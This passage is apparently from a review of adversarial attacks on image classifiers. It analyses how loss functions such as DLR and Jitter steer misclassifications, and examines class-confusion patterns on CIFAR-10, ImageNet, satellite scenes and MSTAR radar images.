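DLR = −(z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the image correctly. It reaches 0 when the second-highest logit equals that of the true class, and becomes positive when the image is misclassified.

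The only wrong class in the numerator is the one with the highest logit. The denominator strengthens the bias toward that class, because the loss falls when the third-highest logit rises. Suppose a picture of a cat has logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for frog, with every other class lower.

| Cat | Dog | Frog | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | −0.67 |
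| 5 | 3 | 3 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | −0.50 |

Raising the dog logit by one increases the loss, while raising the frog logit by one reduces it. If only the frog logit moved, the loss would fall to −1 before rising again, and would return to its starting value only when the frog logit reached 4. An attack designed to raise the loss at every step will rarely follow that path, though it can still end in another class if a large early step changes the order of the logits. Ordinary PGD has a milder form of the same bias because it weights every wrong class by its probability.

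Following the highest wrong logit can even make an attack fail. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one input and two wrong classes. One wrong class overtakes the true class at the left end of the permitted range, while the other gets closer to it on the right but never overtakes it. From a random starting point, the attack goes right half the time and fails, so two attempts have a 75% chance of success. Aiming at each wrong class in turn always succeeds. In a million trials with random linear classifiers and three classes, the usual attack with two attempts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that could be attacked, and on 92.39% of those with only one wrong class within reach.

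On CIFAR-10, PGD appears to succeed only slightly less often than an attack aimed at every class. Gowal and colleagues' attack, which aimed at every class, reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 44.03%, compared with 45.8% after twenty steps of PGD in the original tests. But success rates don't show how often the loss function determines which of two reachable wrong classes an image ends up in.

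An experiment by Tian, Kuang and colleagues in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* gives a rough estimate. Their adversarially trained network classified 200 attacked cats as dogs. They then removed all dogs from the training set, retrained the network and attacked the same pictures again. The retrained network classified 119 of the 200 as cats. For those pictures, "dog" was probably the only wrong class the attack could reach, so no choice of loss would have produced "frog". For the other 81, the attack could reach another wrong class, at least after retraining. The estimate is rough because retraining without dogs can move every boundary in the network.

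### Adding noise to reach other classes

Schwinn and colleagues suspected that attacks were missing some errors because they concentrated on so few classes. They designed a loss called Jitter to reach more of them. Jitter divides the logits by the largest of their absolute values, multiplies them by 10 and turns them into probabilities p, so the attack also works on networks with unusually large or small logits. It then adds random noise n and measures the distance to the correct answer Y, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others:

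L = ‖p + n − Y‖

In this loss's gradient, the weight of each wrong class k is proportional to p_k + n_k, its probability plus noise. If "dog" has a probability of 0.2 and "frog" 0.1, noise of −0.05 and +0.15 changes their weights to 0.15 and 0.25, so "frog" gets the larger weight until the next step, which uses new noise. Once the network gives a wrong answer, Jitter also divides the loss by the size of the perturbation, which favors smaller changes to the picture.

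Jitter beat three other losses on all 19 networks. Its largest gain, 13.8 percentage points over the next-best loss, came on a network by Jin and Rinard, one of two that Schwinn and colleagues excluded from their error count. Adding noise lowered that network's accuracy from 18.13% to 7.54%. On the 17 networks included in the count, Jitter's gains ranged from 0.11 to 2.29 points, with a median of 0.52. So on most of these networks, the DLR attack's narrow choice of classes caused it to miss few additional failures.

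Schwinn and colleagues compared the losses on one network, by Ding and colleagues, to see which classes the attacks reached. They chose this network because Jitter did much better on it than DLR, lowering its accuracy to 47.85%, compared with 51.29% for DLR. They marked a cell of the confusion matrix if an attack had moved at least one picture into it. Jitter reached considerably more cells than DLR. The DLR attack never succeeded against the car and truck classes, so it did not produce the car↔truck pair on this network. A pair can therefore be missing because the attack is too weak to produce it, even if the network can confuse the two classes.

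A single picture is enough to fill a yes-or-no cell, so the cells show little about how common each error was. The difference in accuracy amounts to about 344 extra errors out of roughly 5,200. These extra errors could fill many new cells without changing which class pairs account for most of the errors. Jitter may also have changed the wrong label on pictures that were already misclassified under DLR. Only counts for each cell would show whether the main pairs made up a smaller share of the errors.

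### Testing the background explanation

Schwinn and colleagues proposed that shared backgrounds explain the confusions between plane↔ship, deer↔frog and deer↔bird, but they did not test this by altering the backgrounds. Tian and colleagues did alter backgrounds, though with other classes.

The researchers added coloured backgrounds to images of handwritten digits, which normally have a plain black background, in both the training and test sets. Some digits, such as 2 and 3, shared a background, while others, such as 2 and 5, did not. After adversarial training, attacked digits were confused only with digits that shared their background. The effect was much weaker on unattacked digits. Shared backgrounds can therefore cause classes to be confused under attack, at least when backgrounds indicate the class as reliably as they did in this artificial set.

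The next test used the 1,000 cat pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. Tian and colleagues had noticed that the cat pictures most resistant to attack had pure white backgrounds, so they replaced the background of every cat picture with white. The network was trained with TRADES, an adversarial training method that penalises any difference between the network's predictions for an ordinary picture and for the attacked version.

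| Network's answer | Unaltered | White background | Attacked | White background, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (correct) | 710 | 742 | 262 | 403 |
| dog | 88 | 59 | 254 | 136 |
| frog | 64 | 63 | 139 | 116 |
| deer | 38 | 13 | 113 | 80 |
| bird | 43 | 48 | 82 | 72 |
| airplane | 18 | 39 | 34 | 76 |
| the other four classes | 39 | 36 | 116 | 117 |

With white backgrounds, the number of attacked cats that the network classified as dogs fell from 254 to 136, or from 34% of the errors to 23%. That share is still about twice the 11.1% expected by chance, so the background explains some of the cat→dog errors but probably not all of them. Cat→airplane errors more than doubled, perhaps because a plain white background resembles a bright sky.

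However, if the training set contains many cats on white, the new background may have added evidence for "cat" rather than removed evidence for "dog". Testing a second colour would have helped to separate these explanations. The experiment also does not show whether water and sky cause the plane↔ship confusion, although backgrounds seem the most natural explanation for that pair.

In the same table, the attack raised the number of errors from 290 to 738 but changed their distribution only a little. "Dog" received 30% of the errors before the attack and 34% after it, "frog" 22% and 19%, and "deer" 13% and 15%. The change was small even though the attack, a version of PGD that enlarges the differences between the logits, concentrates on the most likely wrong classes more than ordinary PGD does. On this network at least, the attack mostly produced more of the errors that the network already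 made.

### Whether adversarial training sharpens the pairs

In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) compared two ResNet-18 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. They attacked both on CIFAR-10 using twenty steps of PGD and perturbations of up to 8/255, first without a target and then with each of the nine wrong classes as the target. The targeted attacks are the better test of distance because they don't favor the runner-up class.

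On the adversarially trained network, attack success rates depended on whether the classes were animals or vehicles. Attacks turned animals into other animals fairly easily, but untargeted attacks almost never turned vehicles into animals. Targeted attacks also succeeded less often between the two groups than within them. This division was less clear on the standard network.

A standard network may have too little resistance for a pattern to appear. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran targeted PGD on a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the attack reached its target 99.4% of the time with a budget of only 4/255. As with Pixle's pixel-copying attack, success rates that high no longer distinguish near classes from distant ones. Adversarial training pushes boundaries away from the pictures, which puts the more distant classes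 out of reach. The groups would then stand out even if the order of the distances had not changed. Direct measurements of these distances found that adversarial training spreads the nearby classes more evenly, so a sharper division between animals and vehicles need not mean sharper pairs within each group.

Bai and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the networks. They removed the nonlinear parts, which leaves a linear classifier with one set of weights per class, and compared the directions of these weights. In the adversarially trained network, the weights for two animals pointed in similar directions, while the weights for an animal and a vehicle pointed in nearly opposite directions. They conclude that related classes share more features.

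In the distance formula for linear classifiers, similar weights make the denominator ‖w_y − w_k‖ smaller, which increases the distance to the boundary for any given gap between the logits. Cats and dogs can therefore be close neighbours only if the gap between their logits is small enough to offset the smaller denominator. This would happen if most cat pictures contained many of the features that raise the dog logit.

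Tian and colleagues' adversarially trained networks also rarely mistook a class in one broad group for a class in another. On STL-10, whose classes are much like those of CIFAR-10, attacks almost never made the networks classify dogs as trucks.

Adversarial training also increases the differences in accuracy between classes. In Tian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the variance between classes was 28 times as large as with standard training. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the differences grew on ImageNet too, even for unaltered pictures. As a result, a pair like cat↔dog can seem stronger in a confusion matrix because the network makes more errors on both classes.

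### "Cat" as a collecting class

Symmetric pairs can coexist with a class that receives errors from many others. *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis* (Medi, Grabinski and Keuper, 2024) used a class false positive score to measure how often networks mistake other classes for a given class. The score is the share of a network's errors in which it wrongly assigns a picture to that class. If errors were spread evenly over ten classes, each class would score 10%.

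They computed the score for six adversarially trained networks of different design. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, "airplane" and "cat" scored highest, and "cat" stayed highest when the pictures had noise, blur and other ordinary distortions. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, the networks' average confusion matrix had conspicuously many errors in the "cat" column. Targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 also produced "cat" more often than "deer" with a budget of only 2/255. Some dog→cat errors may therefore come from a general tendency to predict "cat" more than from anything specific to dogs.

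Medi and colleagues suggest that cat pictures vary so much that the cat region has a complicated shape, with a boundary close to almost every picture. They did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the boundary is positioned so that the network labels pictures "cat" readily. Such a network will classify more cats correctly and more of the other animals wrongly. This fits their results on unaltered pictures, where accuracy was below average for birds, deer and dogs, but not for cats.

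The pattern is not universal. Tian and colleagues found that cats were the least resistant class with four training methods and every attack they tried. They also moved the boundary between cats and dogs by changing how heavily TRADES penalises changes in the network's predictions under attack. When they lowered the penalty's weight from 6 to 0.5 for dogs alone, accuracy on attacked dogs fell from 43.0% to 34.1%, and accuracy on attacked cats rose from 26.2% to 33.6%. The images themselves make the two classes easy to confuse, but which one is more often misclassified as the other depends partly on such details of training.

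### Shared sensitive regions

If adversarial training made networks sensitive to the same parts of a picture, that could help explain why so many of them fail on the same pictures. Two recent papers looked for this overlap on ImageNet, partly by making adversarial images on one network and testing them on others.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures to resist attack. For the main comparison, they used four small architectures to make adversarial images from 2,000 pictures, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested the images on eight larger architectures. They used a standard and an adversarially trained version of each architecture. The table gives the average accuracy of the tested networks, so lower numbers mean more successful transfer.

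| Images made on | Tested on adversarially trained networks | Tested on standard networks |
|---|---|---|
| adversarially trained networks | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| standard networks | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The first column of results gives the most useful comparison because the tested networks are the same in both rows. Images from other adversarially trained networks reduced the tested networks' accuracy to 13.16%, while images from standard networks left it at 48.09%.

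Awad and colleagues attribute this to adversarially trained networks relying on the same meaningful parts of an object. As evidence, they marked the pixels that most influenced the answer in a set of pictures. On a photograph of an ostrich, the marks for an adversarially trained network covered the head, body and legs, while those for a standard network covered feather texture and patches of background. A few pictures that illustrate the explanation aren't enough to establish it for dozens of architectures.

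Wang and colleagues warn that a budget of 16/255 can exaggerate transfer, because changes that large may damage a picture enough to confuse many networks that share no particular weakness. To compare sensitivity more directly, they mapped whether raising each colour value in a picture would noticeably increase a network's loss, noticeably decrease it or do neither. Across 100 pictures, the maps of four adversarially trained networks with different designs resembled one another, while any comparison that involved a standard network gave a similarity near zero.

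The overlap led to only modest transfer. With a budget of 4/255, images made on one of the four adversarially trained networks fooled another 5.8% of the time on average. This was 12% to 23% of the success rate of a direct attack, depending on the network. With a budget of 16/255, the average rose to 37.2%, which supports the warning about large budgets.

Shared sensitivity better explains why networks fail on the same picture than why they give it the same wrong label. Two networks can be sensitive to the same pixels and still give different wrong labels when those pixels change, so how often their wrong labels match has to be measured separately.

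A deliberate search can also expose differences between adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of such classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two labels for each. On pictures designed to make a given classifier disagree with another, its answers matched individual people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance. The majority choice of the other people matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Because the pictures were made to produce disagreements, they can't show how common disagreements are, but adversarial training clearly does not give every network the same decision boundaries.

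## Seven networks on ImageNet's thousand classes

CIFAR-10 has a single class for dogs, but the standard version of ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so an attack on a picture of a dog can make a network label it as another breed or as something as different as a teapot. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Pintor and colleagues (2021) examined 289,244 cases in which an image made to fool one network also fooled another. The second network usually gave a label it had already ranked among its top five for the unaltered picture, and it usually mistook dogs for other kinds of dog. The attacks aimed at random classes, so their targets do not explain this pattern, but the way the researchers selected the images probably strengthened it.

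### How the researchers made the images

Five of the seven networks are convolutional: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The other two, ViT-Base and ViT-Large, are vision transformers. Ozbulak and colleagues started with ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and kept the 19,025 that all seven networks classified correctly.

They took the adversarial images from their own earlier experiment, which Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) describe in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. That experiment used three attacks, and they kept the images from two of them for the new analysis. One was PGD, with 50 steps and a budget of 38/255. The other, which Carlini and Wagner published in 2017, has no fixed budget. It minimises the sum of the squared changes to the colour values plus a penalty f, which depends on how far the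 logit of a chosen wrong class c is ahead of all the others:

f = max( max_{i≠c} z_i − z_c , −κ )

With κ = 20, the value in this experiment, the penalty keeps falling until the chosen class leads by 20.

Both attacks therefore aimed for a specific wrong class. The researchers picked this class at random and, if the attack failed, tried again with another, up to five times per picture. After each step they tested the altered picture on the other six networks, and they saved the smallest perturbation that worked. The paper calls the resulting transfers "untargeted" only in the sense that the researchers accepted any wrong label from the second network.

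PGD produced 173,549 of the transfers and the Carlini–Wagner attack produced 115,695. The same photograph can appear in up to 84 transfers, because seven networks form 42 ordered pairs and there are two attacks. On average, a photograph appears 15 times.

### Mistakes within a collection

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English that links each word to more general ones. A Rhodesian ridgeback is a canine, a canine is a mammal, a mammal is a vertebrate, and so on up to "organism". Ozbulak and colleagues call the set of classes under each general word a collection. The two largest are organisms, with 410 classes, and artifacts, with 522. A mistake is within a collection if both the true class and the predicted class belong to it. If a network mistakes a ridgeback for a redbone, another hound, the mistake is within the canines and every larger collection that contains them.

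Large collections will have high shares of mistakes within the collection even if errors fall at random. Ozbulak and colleagues point this out but do not correct for it, so this report adds the two chance columns below. A picture from a collection of n classes has 999 possible wrong labels, of which n − 1 are in the same collection, so (n − 1)/999 of random errors would fall there.

| Collection | Classes | Errors within it | Expected by chance | Times chance | Errors in the top five |
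|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 6.6 | 75.7% |
| bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 12 | 71.3% |
| insect | 27 | 56.9% | 2.6% | 22 | 70.5% |
| hoofed mammal | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% | 28 | 71.6% |
| feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 43 | 75.9% |
| wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 14 | 80.0% |
| clothing | 49 | 38.8% | 4.8% | 8.1 | 70.8% |
| device | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 2.7 | 68.7% |
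| mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.5 | 63.8% |

Dogs have the highest share in the table, but after the correction they are at 6.6 times chance, well behind hoofed mammals at 28. The ratio has a ceiling that differs between collections. Even if every error on a canine picture produced another canine, the ratio would be only 7.7, while for hoofed mammals it could reach 62. The gap therefore does not mean that networks confuse hoofed mammals more selectively. Comparing single classes is fairer. On canine pictures, the average canine class received about 37 times as many errors as the average class outside the collection. The figure is 49 for hoofed mammals and less than 4 for devices.

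A high share could also arise if networks label all sorts of altered pictures as dogs, just as adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks tend to predict "cat". The tables give no column totals, so one cannot rule this out for other animals. Few of the errors on artifact pictures can have gone to dogs, though, because only 10.7% fell outside the artifact classes, compared with 48% expected by chance.

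### Why artifacts look different

Canines and devices are collections of nearly equal size, yet canine pictures stayed within theirs two and a half times as often. The last column of the table suggests that this has more to do with WordNet than with the networks. It gives the share of errors that went to one of the five classes the second network had ranked highest for the unaltered picture. The top class was always the correct one, so this leaves four wrong classes out of 999, or 0.4% by chance. The overall share was 71.1%, and 59.6% of the errors went to the second or third class alone. (The text of the paper gives a count of 215,717 for the top five, which would be 74.6%, but the abstract agrees with the table.)

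By this measure, artifacts (70.2%) hardly differ from organisms (72.8%). The networks almost never misclassified a picture of a mechanism as another mechanism, but 63.8% of their errors on these pictures still went to the top five. The networks evidently found these pictures similar to classes that WordNet places in other categories.

WordNet groups things by meaning, which usually matches appearance for animals but often doesn't for manufactured objects. The paper's supplemental materials include a picture of red wine that several networks classified as a goblet and a shower curtain that they classified as a mosquito net. Wine is a drink and a goblet is a vessel, so the first mistake crosses between main branches, although photographs of wine tend to have a glass in them. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) show a similar case in which an attack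 changed the predicted label from mixing bowl to eggnog. They note that pictures of eggnog always contain a bowl-like container. The share of mistakes that stay within a collection therefore understates how often a mistake between two objects makes visual sense.

Ordinary mistakes on ImageNet are also mostly between related classes. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) trained one ResNet-18 to sort images into ten broad groups and another to sort them into the 253 classes within those groups. The first was right 96.5% of the time and the second 71.2%. If the second network confused the broad groups as rarely as the first did, about one in eight of its errors crossed between groups. This estimate is rough because the two networks learned different tasks, but it suggests that the attacks exploit much the same confusions that occur without them.

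### Each attack and each network

The two attacks gave similar results. Canine pictures stayed canine in 85.7% of transfers with PGD and 83.2% with the Carlini–Wagner attack, and hoofed mammals stayed within their collection in 44.5% and 44.1%. This similarity is weaker support than it seems, because both attacks aimed at random classes and the researchers saved the smallest successful perturbation from each.

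The networks differed more. The next table groups the transfers by the network that the image fooled.

| Fooled network | Canine to canine | Bird to bird | Hoofed to hoofed | Device to device | Organisms, top five | Artifacts, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.7% | 71.1% | 40.2% | 33.8% | 86.8% | 83.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 80.2% | 65.3% | 36.6% | 29.3% | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| VGG-16 | 85.5% | 78.3% | 51.2% | 32.7% | 68.7% | 66.0% |
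| ResNet-50 | 87.7% | 83.3% | 51.5% | 36.4% | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.0% | 76.6% | 51.5% | 39.3% | 75.3% | 71.5% |
| ViT-Base | 85.7% | 60.0% | 45.7% | 36.9% | 55.6% | 56.2% |
| ViT-Large | 88.4% | 63.6% | 47.8% | 40.8% | 62.0% | 63.2% |

All seven networks mistook canines for other canines at least 80% of the time, and mistook devices for other devices much less often. In every row, canines rank first, followed by birds, hoofed mammals and devices. This pattern holds in both AlexNet and a vision transformer, so it probably does not depend on a particular architecture. The shares for the top five vary more, from 86.8% for organisms on AlexNet to 55.6% on ViT-Base.

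### Random targets and similar answers

The random targets matter because most of the attacks described so far favour likely wrong classes. A targeted attack does the opposite. It lowers the loss −log p_c for the chosen class c, so each step follows the direction

−∇L = Σ_{k≠c} p_k (∇z_c − ∇z_k)

This raises the logit of the chosen class and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own class's probability. At first it lowers the true class's logit the most, but it also lowers the runner-up's. The loss on the first network therefore pushes a dog image towards other dog classes only if the target is one of them, as about 13% of random targets are.

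The second network nevertheless classified the image as another canine 84.6% of the time, and only about one transfer in fifty ended in the target class. The most likely explanation is that the attack's two effects, lowering the true class's score and raising the target's, carry over unequally. Suppose the second network gives an unaltered picture logits of 12 for ridgeback, 10 for redbone and 2 for teapot, and the attack on the first network targets "teapot". If the perturbation lowers the ridgeback logit by 3 on the second network and raises the teapot logit by 3, the logits become 9, 10 and 5. The second network now classifies the picture as "redbone", even though the attack did not raise that logit, because redbone was already close behind ridgeback.

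Ozbulak and colleagues do not test this explanation, but their results for the vision transformers fit it. About two thirds of the images that fooled ViT-Base came from ViT-Large, and nearly as large a share of those that fooled ViT-Large came from ViT-Base. Because the two networks are so similar, more of the push towards the random class should carry over from one to the other and draw the image away from its nearest neighbours. These two networks also have the fewest errors in the top five.

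The target does influence the final label somewhat. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) ran five attacks on three networks and aimed each at either the most or the least similar class. The final label was further from the true class with the least similar target than with the most similar one, by about a third of the full ranking of classes. This average includes attacks that reached their target, which was chosen to be distant, so it does not show how far the label is from the true class when an attack misses its target.

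### Easy pictures and large perturbations

Ozbulak and colleagues chose a budget of 38/255, almost five times the usual one for CIFAR-10, to obtain many transfers. In their earlier experiment, plain noise or a change of contrast within the same limit, without any attack, changed the label of 9,615 of the 19,025 pictures on at least one network. Some of the transfers may therefore reflect general damage to the picture, which would also lower the evidence for the true class and make the runner-up class the top prediction.

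A large budget by itself should spread the errors out, since it brings more distant classes within reach. Choosing targets at random also removes one bias towards similar classes. But the researchers saved the smallest perturbation that fooled the second network, which introduces another such bias, because a growing perturbation tends to push the image across the nearest class boundary first. If they had let every attack run to the end, some of those ridgebacks might have gone from "redbone" to another class.

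AlexNet, from 2012, is much less accurate than the later networks, so requiring all seven to classify a picture correctly excluded 62% of the validation set. Based on ImageNet's 50 validation pictures per class, about 66% of the bird pictures passed, but only 38% of the canines and 30% of the devices. The remaining pictures are probably clear, typical examples, and the results may not hold for harder ones.

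Among the pictures that passed, canine pictures produced 21 transfers each on average, compared with 14 for artifacts and 12 for birds. This may be because a dog has many similar classes that could be a strong runner-up. In the earlier experiment, pictures with a strong runner-up needed smaller perturbations and transferred more often. The overall figure of 71.1% therefore gives extra weight to pictures that were already near a boundary.

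### Whether another breed counts as a success

Researchers usually rank attacks by how often they change the label. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that this rate is misleading on ImageNet, because many of the changes are "plausible misclassifications" that a network might make anyway. On their poster, they go further and call most of them "genuine misclassifications". They ask whether confusing two brown breeds of dog should count as much as a self-driving car misreading a road sign. They don't set a rule, but they want researchers to consider the class hierarchy when evaluating attacks.

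The number of successes depends heavily on which misclassifications count. Excluding canines misclassified as other canines removes 45,089 of the 53,294 successes on canine pictures. The same rule for devices removes only 8,235 of 24,436, even though the errors on devices went to the top five almost as often.

Mopuri and colleagues had already proposed ways to measure the severity of a mistake, which a plain count of changed labels ignores. One counts an attack as successful only if the true class falls below a given rank in the network's ranking of classes. Another uses the Wu–Palmer similarity of the true and predicted labels, which is twice the depth of their closest common ancestor in WordNet divided by the sum of their own depths. Two labels at depth 10 with a common ancestor at depth 8 score 0.8, so confusing them would not count as a successful attack if the threshold were 0.7. In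 tests with 10,000 pictures on four networks, DeepFool almost always swapped the first and second labels, and it never pushed the true class below third place. PGD, with a budget of about 10/255, often pushed it much further down.

Other papers build the distinction into the attack or the score. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts the labels into broad groups and prevents its attack from choosing a wrong label in the same group. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, also require the broad group to change, because mistaking a Persian cat for a Siamese poses little danger to a self-driving car, while mistaking a cat for a speed sign may be dangerous. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) considers the usual goal too easy and counts an attack as successful only if the image is classified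 outside a broader WordNet label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) grades mistakes by degree instead of using a cut-off, so a network scores worse for confusing an English foxhound with a fire truck than with an Irish wolfhound.

The security objection is that an attacker has still changed the network's answer. Mopuri and colleagues acknowledge that, for robustness, all changed labels count equally and a robust system should avoid every one. Distance in WordNet also doesn't measure harm. ImageNet's 17 snake classes include both garter snakes and cobras, and a network that confuses the two has still chosen a snake, though cobras are far more dangerous. The road-sign example has the same weakness. A car's dangerous error may well be mistaking one road sign for another, and any sensible hierarchy would place those two labels close together.

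Each side is right about a different use of the number. Counting every changed label is the right way to test whether a network can withstand an attacker, but estimating the damage an attack would do requires knowing how harmful particular mistakes are in a particular application, which WordNet doesn't include.

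## Satellite and radar images

Satellite images usually show whole scenes, such as a beach or a car park, rather than single objects such as cats or dogs. They often have no clear foreground or background because the camera looks straight down. Adversarial mistakes on these images still seem to collect in a few classes. Researchers in this field call this tendency attack selectivity, a term introduced in *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), which linked it to similarity between classes. Later work on radar images, artificial clouds and artificial fog found some class pairs that recur in every network tested, but also found common wrong labels that differ between networks.

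### Attack selectivity in satellite scenes

Chen and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, InceptionV1 and ResNet50, on each of three datasets of overhead images. UC Merced (UCM) has 21 classes of land use, such as harbor, forest and golf course, NWPU has 45 classes, and CLRS has 25. The team ran two untargeted attacks on the networks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that raises the loss, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes several, like PGD without the random start. The team counted an attack as successful only if the network was more than 70% confident in the right label before the attack and more than 70% confident in the wrong label after it.

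| Collection | Network | Test accuracy | FGSM successes | BIM successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | InceptionV1 | 71.73% | 0 | 13 |
| UCM | ResNet50 | 78.52% | 1,449 | 1,450 |
| NWPU | InceptionV1 | 86.71% | 28 | 94 |
| NWPU | ResNet50 | 89.62% | 3,608 | 3,608 |
| CLRS | InceptionV1 | 81.17% | 56 | 130 |
| CLRS | ResNet50 | 84.24% | 1,927 | 1,933 |

The paper's success rates are mostly consistent with totals of 1,680 attacked images for UCM, 25,200 for NWPU and 12,000 for CLRS. About four fifths of these were training images, so the results may not fully apply to new images.

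Chen and colleagues report that InceptionV1's errors fell into a few classes, while ResNet50's counts were fairly even across classes. InceptionV1 made only 13 errors, too few to spread evenly over 20 wrong classes. Nearly all the successes came from ResNet50, so its even counts would be some evidence against attack selectivity if they were counts of wrong labels. The paper's wording also allows them to be counts of true classes. That reading fits better with Chen and colleagues' remark that most of the wrong labels were "beach".

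### Measuring distance between classes

To explain the selectivity, Chen and colleagues tested whether the wrong labels belonged to classes that the network represented as similar. They used a program called t-SNE to turn the numbers each picture produced in the network's last layer into a point on a flat map. They measured how far pictures of one class lay from the centres of the other classes and checked whether the adversarial labels were among the five nearest classes.

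In the paper's examples, all from ResNet50 on UCM, the wrong labels were among the five nearest classes. The paper's explanation is that a small perturbation can move an image's features only a short distance, so the image ends up in a neighbouring class.

This test is lenient because UCM has only 20 wrong classes for each picture. A random wrong label would be among the five nearest 25% of the time, and two different ones would both be among them about 5% of the time (5/20 × 4/19). A high success rate over all 21 classes would be convincing, but Chen and colleagues give only a few examples and no overall rate.

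Distances on the map are also unreliable. t-SNE gives each pair of points a probability of being neighbours, based on how close they are in the original features, and then arranges the points on the map to reproduce those probabilities. Two classes that are fairly far apart and two that are extremely far apart both have probabilities close to zero, so the second pair will not necessarily be further apart on the map. Points that are close together on the map are usually close in the original features, but the gaps between clusters can change with the random starting arrangement. Measuring distances in the last layer itself would have avoided the problem, and later researchers did something similar by comparing the directions that represent each class inside a network.

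Distances to class centres can mislead even without t-SNE. Suppose an image lies 3 units from the centre of a compact class with radius 1, and 5 units from the centre of a broad class with radius 4. The compact class has the nearer centre, but the broad class has the nearer edge, at 1 unit away compared with 2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider the shape of the clusters.

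In one example, the network recognised an airplane with 99.81% confidence, then labelled the adversarial version "beach" with 99.87% confidence. "Beach" may have no particular resemblance to airplanes and instead be a collecting class, like "cat" in some adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The distance test can't distinguish this explanation from similarity in feature space. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Attack Selectivity of Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification*, added a simple convolutional network to the experiments and again attributed the errors to similarity in feature space.

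### Ten vehicles on radar

Radar images are a different kind of test because non-experts can hardly tell the classes apart. Synthetic aperture radar sends radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a picture. The MSTAR collection contains radar pictures of ten military and utility vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer.

In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained eight networks on MSTAR, with test accuracies between 96.3% and 98.1%. They attacked 1,000 test images, 100 per class, that all eight networks had classified correctly. Their attack adds the simulated echoes of one to three small reflectors, such as an attacker might fix to a vehicle. It adjusts seven parameters of each reflector, including its position, strength, length and orientation,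 to raise the network's loss. On average, one reflector fooled the networks 53.7% of the time, two 77.1% and three 87.2%.

With three reflectors, each network misclassified about 87 of the 100 pictures in an average class. Peng and colleagues found that each class was mistaken mainly for between two and five others, whereas an even spread would put about ten pictures in each of the nine wrong classes. The matrices were partly symmetric and similar across the eight networks. The strength of the pattern varies a good deal between vehicles, since two classes out of nine would be a strong concentration but five are more than half.

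Their main example is the D7 bulldozer, which networks mostly mistook for the ZIL131 truck, the ZSU234 anti-aircraft vehicle or the T62 tank. They write that this holds for various attacks and networks. The matrices they print cover only the attack with three reflectors, and they rely on two earlier studies for the agreement between attacks.

Because the pattern recurs, Peng and colleagues trace it partly to the MSTAR data and "more fundamentally, the targets themselves". They suggest that attacks could be used to find vehicle similarities that people can't see in the pictures.

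A separate experiment on 100 pictures partly supports this. Attacks with a single reflector succeeded 45.6% of the time when the search started on the vehicle or its radar shadow, and 20.9% when it started in the background. The one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 showed a similar difference between foreground and background. So the networks are most sensitive around the vehicle, although the experiment does not show whether the starting point changes which wrong label the networks give.

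However, the eight networks also learned from the same images, and MSTAR lists only one serial number for each class in this part of the collection. The "D7" class is therefore a single bulldozer, recorded from all sides at one downward angle for training and at a slightly different one for testing. Any similarities among the networks could come from that bulldozer or the recording conditions rather than from bulldozers in general.

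The number of training pictures could also matter. All three of the D7's usual wrong labels belong to classes with 299 training pictures, the most in the set, while four of the other classes have only 232 to 256. This may be a coincidence, since three labels picked at random would avoid those four smaller classes about one time in eight. A training set with the same number of pictures in each class would settle whether it is.

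Although the matrices were similar, images made with three reflectors on one network fooled another only 25.7% of the time on average. The networks had similar sets of vulnerable class pairs, but the reflectors that caused the mistakes usually differed from one network to another.

### Artificial clouds and fog

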